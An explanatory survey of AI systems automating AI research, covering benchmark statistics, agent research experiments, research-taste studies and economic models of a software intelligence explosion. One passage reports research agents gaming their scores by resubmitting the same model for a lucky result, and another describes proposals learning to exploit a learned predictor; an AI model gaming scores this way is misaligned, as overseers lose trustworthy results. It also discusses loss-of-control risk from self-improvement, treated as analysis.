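Two runs of the same recipe usually end with different scores, because a random number called the *seed* determines the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a researcher wants to detect a true gain of 0.2 points. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The number of runs they need for each version is

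n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the gain. That gives 16 × 0.5²/0.2² = 100 runs of each version, or 200 in total.

This can be expensive even for small models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours of computing on one B200, a recent Nvidia chip. At the paper's prices a run costs about $625, so the 200 runs in the comparison would cost $125,000. Detecting a gain of one point would take only four runs of each version, or about $5,000. By contrast, most test suites for ordinary programs cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time.

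Researchers can save money by testing several changes at once. If ten changes each add 0.2 points and the gains add up, one run with all ten and one without them would be enough to detect the 2-point total. But the researchers wouldn't know which changes had helped or whether any had done harm.

Trying many methods and keeping the best can also make the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.3 points above the average by luck alone. Running the winner again with new seeds would expose this, but a method that suits the quirks of one benchmark would keep its advantage there. To detect that, the researcher needs a different benchmark that played no part in the choice.

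A new method can also improve small models but lose its advantage in larger ones. In an invented example, a standard method's error is 100·N^(−0.10), where N is the model's size relative to a small test model, and a new method's error is 90·N^(−0.08). The new method's error is 10% lower in the test model and about 7% lower in a model 4.7 times as large. The errors are equal at about 194 times the test model's size, and at 1,000 times the new method's error is about 3% higher. A researcher can test several sizes and extend the trend, but random variation between training runs makes a small difference in slope hard to measure.

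### Engineering and research with a fixed score

AI has improved most clearly on work where someone else sets the goal and a machine can measure the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

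Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so training a real model would not become 52 times faster. Comparing Claude models is more informative because they all did the same task. But the task is close to ordinary coding, since it is scored by a timer and correctness checks and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the small model was worth training.

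In another Anthropic project, Claude agents had to design their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

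*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a similar experiment with stronger checks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one chip.

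The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a method raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, it had achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method got no credit if the model failed to improve on any one benchmark. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

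For every fault, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not generalise when agents worked against only one benchmark, so the variety of checks mattered.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was unequal. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents worked by trial and error and, on average, passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Their reported result was the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards.

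Some agents tried to exploit this bias. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported.

Agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Quick and fairly reliable scoring seems to reduce the need for good initial ideas, because an agent can try a hundred mediocre ones and keep what works. Trying many ideas would help much less if each attempt took a month. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on harder faults, since some may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

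They also ran a test closer to commercial development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65% in about 60 hours. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered the same ten faults, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could have replaced the rest of that training.

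### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had to decide for themselves what would answer a research question. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the "personas" that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differs from the data a model is built to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

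The agents did all the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers, however, rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the reviewers' own early ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to build the detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge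 leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers read the agents' drafts many times and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running the better experiments the papers needed. A developer might be able to train a model on such reviews, but this study doesn't show how accurate they are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

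Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found better data, from a real situation in which conditions had changed, but made most of the same mistakes and used up its budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team included Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and the paper discloses this as a possible bias. The unanimous rejections are still good evidence that these agents failed, since even the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers. The rejections are weaker evidence about newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

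### Whether research taste can be trained

*Research taste* is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The argument that it is hard to train starts with slow feedback. If the value of a research question becomes clear only after five years, a developer can't wait that long to score each of a million practice attempts, and quicker substitutes such as peer review are unreliable.

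Human researchers face the same delay, and most see the long-term results of only a few dozen projects in a career. They must acquire much of their taste in other ways, such as reading about past work, listening to experienced colleagues and running small experiments. An AI could learn from some of the same sources. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

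*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could learn from past research, including results that took years to arrive, to predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, with a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly 77% of the time. General-purpose models such as o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same tool. The trained system also beat human experts on questions about language processing. However, the pairs came from conference papers, which leave out many ideas that failed.

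Other researchers have built similar training and test sets. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its winners from public leaderboards. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) fixed a set of 450 training runs before testing whether any model could predict their outcomes, so the researchers could not choose runs that suited a particular model.

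Citations give some indication of which ideas other researchers found useful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses them to train a model that judges ideas, then uses its judgments to train another model that proposes them. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, did something similar with more than 100,000 computer science papers, adjusting for the year of publication. After training, their model produced ideas with higher estimated impact than before. But citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame, and an estimate based on them doesn't show that the new ideas would work.

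Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose changes to the way a language model learns. Testing every proposal in a training programme of ordinary size would have meant 25,600 training runs, at a cost of more than $16 million. They had another language model predict the result of each proposal from records of real experiments, and used the prediction as the training score. This exposes the method to a familiar problem, because

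average real gain = average predicted gain + average prediction error,

where the error is the real gain minus the prediction. Training raises the predicted gain without measuring the error, so the model can learn to make proposals that the predictor overrates. With a fixed set of records, the predictor eventually ranked new proposals worse than random guessing would. The researchers mostly avoided this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records.

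Their fairly small model then beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on held-out tasks. For models that generate text one piece at a time, its average gain was about 2.6 times as large as Sol's (17.06 against 6.51). The researchers measured these gains in real training runs, so the model had not merely learned to get high scores from the predictor. However, 39% of its proposals in that group made results worse, and the experiments covered changes to how small models are trained, not the choice of what to study.

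*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at designing experiments separately from coding. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second AI wrote and ran the code. Human experts used the same coding AI and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the AI needed 10, the AI got a multiplier of 2.

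Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring the computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

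Jaffe and Sherburn's agents beat experts, while those studied by Kirgis and colleagues produced bad papers, but the results are consistent because the tasks differed. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and the scoring method, and chose tasks that were quick and easy to check. The agents in the Kirgis study had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Opus 5.5 is also a newer model, so the difference between the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

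In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to propose small experiments based on seven recent papers and rank them by value before anyone knew the results. A separate AI system attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The six models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourite more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model listed. These comparisons rely on AI judges, whose own taste is uncertain.

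Anthropic's evidence on everyday research judgment is also mixed. The company examined 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers was about to take an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judging model preferred the AI suggestion about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, it would prefer the AI suggestion about 42% of the time.

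How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, people could keep choosing the research questions while AI did most of the work that follows. A badly chosen question would waste more computing power, because AI would run more experiments on it and run them faster.

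## Whether automating AI research speeds itself up

AI research is the checkable field most likely to give power outside checkable fields, because it could produce AI that is also good at persuasion and strategy. An AI company also controls its own code and computers, so its systems could improve the next model without breaking into anything, as intruders must, or waiting for customers to install an update, as software sellers often must. Anthropic warns that full self-improvement of this kind might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

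This form of the reply from software has three requirements:

- More research effort keeps making AI more capable, even after researchers have found the easiest improvements.
- More capable AI adds enough to research effort to keep the process going.
- The gains carry over to fields such as persuasion and business strategy, where feedback is slow.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion might not follow if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short. They ask whether AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing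 power.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing. Suppose that

A = I^r,

where I is all the research done so far and r measures the returns to research. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so the amount of research done each month grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there is twice as much AI labour to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

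| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 7.6 months |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The range therefore covers outcomes from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain within a year.

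They start from an estimate that the training efficiency of image-recognition software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger hardware to write new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time.

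Several of these adjustments are partly guesses, and small changes to them matter. Davidson and Houlden double the first figure as a compromise between a factor of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would be about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

The table also makes the acceleration look stronger than it is in their full model, which accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and for a fixed supply of computing power. With their middle values, each doubling at r = 1.2 is only about 3% shorter than the last. They also assume that software will eventually reach a limit, between a million and ten million billion times its efficiency at the time of full automation.

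Much of the speed in their forecast comes from the start of full automation. They imagine AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that this would immediately make software progress about 8 times faster. Progress could then be very fast for a while even if r was below 1. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

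Using a single r also means assuming that more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in *efficiency*, how much research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks.

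Efficiency and capability each have their own rate of return, and research accelerates only if both rates are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than anything else. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which come from software and research tasks, so it may be too high if AI improves more slowly at research that is hard to check.

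### The computing-power objection

Tadepalli's model counts the computing that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing they need for experiments and for training new models. If they can't test ideas without it, adding more of them will help only for a while. The earlier formula for combining AI's output with human work shows how much this could matter. With equal weights, research output is

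R = (0.5·L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5·K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where L is research labour, K is computing for experiments, both start at 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to R = 2/(1/L + 1/K). With K fixed at 1, unlimited labour can at most double research output.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
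|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether σ is below 1. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argue that a value like that would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledge that manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

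Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ directly from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would remove the objection. When they changed one assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

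The estimates conflict because Whitfill and Wu measured computing in two ways. Suppose the price of computing falls by 90%, but an experiment close to the size of the best models needs 20 times as much computing as before, so it costs twice as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing is measured in units, they seem to be switching to an input that got cheaper, so computing and labour look like substitutes. If it is measured in experiments, they are spending more on something that got more expensive because they can't do without it.

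The data can't show which view is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions, but they show how little outsiders know about how much computing companies use for research.

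Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if progress makes further ideas easier to find. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Supporters of the feedback argument reply that researchers can get more from the same computing by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on smaller models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. Such gains might also reduce the time needed to train each new generation of AI, which can be months. Davidson and Houlden note that growth in computing has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because the frontier models have grown too. Recent progress therefore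 can't have depended on running more and more of these experiments.

There is evidence that some algorithmic progress depends on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scales. If computing power stopped growing, some of that progress might stop too. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the computers they had.

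### What AI companies have measured

Most evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are consistent, because even if Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, by Amdahl's law).

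OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. This is also OpenAI's judgment of its own system. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 by late August, a rate of $150,000 a year over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

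These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much they discover. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. These results might not reflect gains elsewhere in the company, but a bottleneck would produce this pattern of a large rise in spending with no clear rise in results.

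Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms).

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They put the last quantity at 6.5, so the product is above 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

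The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

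This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. In another estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3) and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. But technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of 2% to 4% a point, well below either threshold.

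An experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, gives some evidence that doesn't rely on surveys. Each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. AI agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on low branches but can't reach the high ones. If that is right, a new agent could cause a burst of progress that soon ends. The next agent may find harder improvements, though, and the data on how agents' progress changed with spending come from a single run.

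In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and another economist who worked with his group on these models say they don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws on work from both sides of the dispute, including the studies by Eth and Davidson and by Whitfill and Wu.

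Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark could be right even if progress didn't accelerate, because a system might build its successor no faster than people would have.

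### Whether the gains carry over

A feedback loop in AI research requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If each new model were better than the last at finding ways to reduce the cost of training, progress in training could accelerate. The models' skill at negotiation could still hardly change if developers had little useful data on how real negotiations turn out.

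Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to be concentrated in tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics, games and software development, with much slower progress in messier fields. This would fit the original closed-domain argument fairly well, although an AI that became far better at software would still make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and automate office work.

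The forecasts of a large explosion mostly assume that this problem won't arise. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI's capabilities as much as it has in recent years. That assumption was reasonable when companies were also collecting more data and grading more kinds of work, but it is less certain if automated researchers improve only what they can measure quickly.

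Even within AI research, Amdahl's law limits how much a gain in one part can improve the whole. If AI can reduce only half of the costs of training a model, the total can't fall by more than half.

Automated research could still lead to broad skill if it found a way for AI to learn from fewer scored attempts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow research system, while trying to raise benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. A system using those algorithms could learn more from the records of a thousand companies that had entered new markets, and so might give good advice on a new plan. Like human executives, it would still have to wait years to find out whether its own plan had worked.

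### Broad automation or research automation

Erdil and Barnett doubt that most of AI's effect will come through research. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of growth in US labour productivity between 1988 and 2022. About half of the growth came from investment in equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They accept that automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but expect AI to add more by doing ordinary work.

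They also argue that AI will take over much of that ordinary work first. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job required only abstract reasoning. The others included tasks such as handling samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too. People would therefore see AI change the economy long before it transformed science, and the change would depend on many separate decisions to adopt AI. This would make a sudden transfer of power to one AI company much less likely.

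The example of medical scientists is weak evidence about AI research, which people do mostly on computers. There are also several reasons why companies might automate AI research unusually early:

- AI researchers are very highly paid, so replacing them can be worthwhile even if the AI is expensive to run.
- Research can tolerate many failed attempts if a few succeed, whereas surgery can't.
- Few regulations require a person to do the work.
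- AI companies understand the job well and have private records of how their own staff do it.

Erdil and Barnett point out that scientists have automated parts of their work for decades, including much of the programming, without a dramatic acceleration. But they wrote in early 2025, before coding agents could do most of the engineering in a research project, so the lack of acceleration by then is weak evidence of what newer systems could do.

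Economic value is also a poor measure of power. A government that used AI to design weapons or find flaws in an enemy's software might gain a large military advantage while adding almost nothing to national output. An AI company a year ahead of its rivals in research could have systems that nobody else could match, even if most of its revenue came from selling AI for customer service and bookkeeping.

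Broad automation and research automation can also help each other. When AI does useful work for customers, the revenue can pay for more chips, which allow more experiments and give more power to whoever owns or supplies them. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and find that it could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop alone were too weak. That acceleration would probably be slower, because companies have to build data centres and persuade customers to pay. At present, investors fund much of AI companies' spending, so a company can buy computing before its customers have adopted AI widely, but only while investors expect that adoption to happen.
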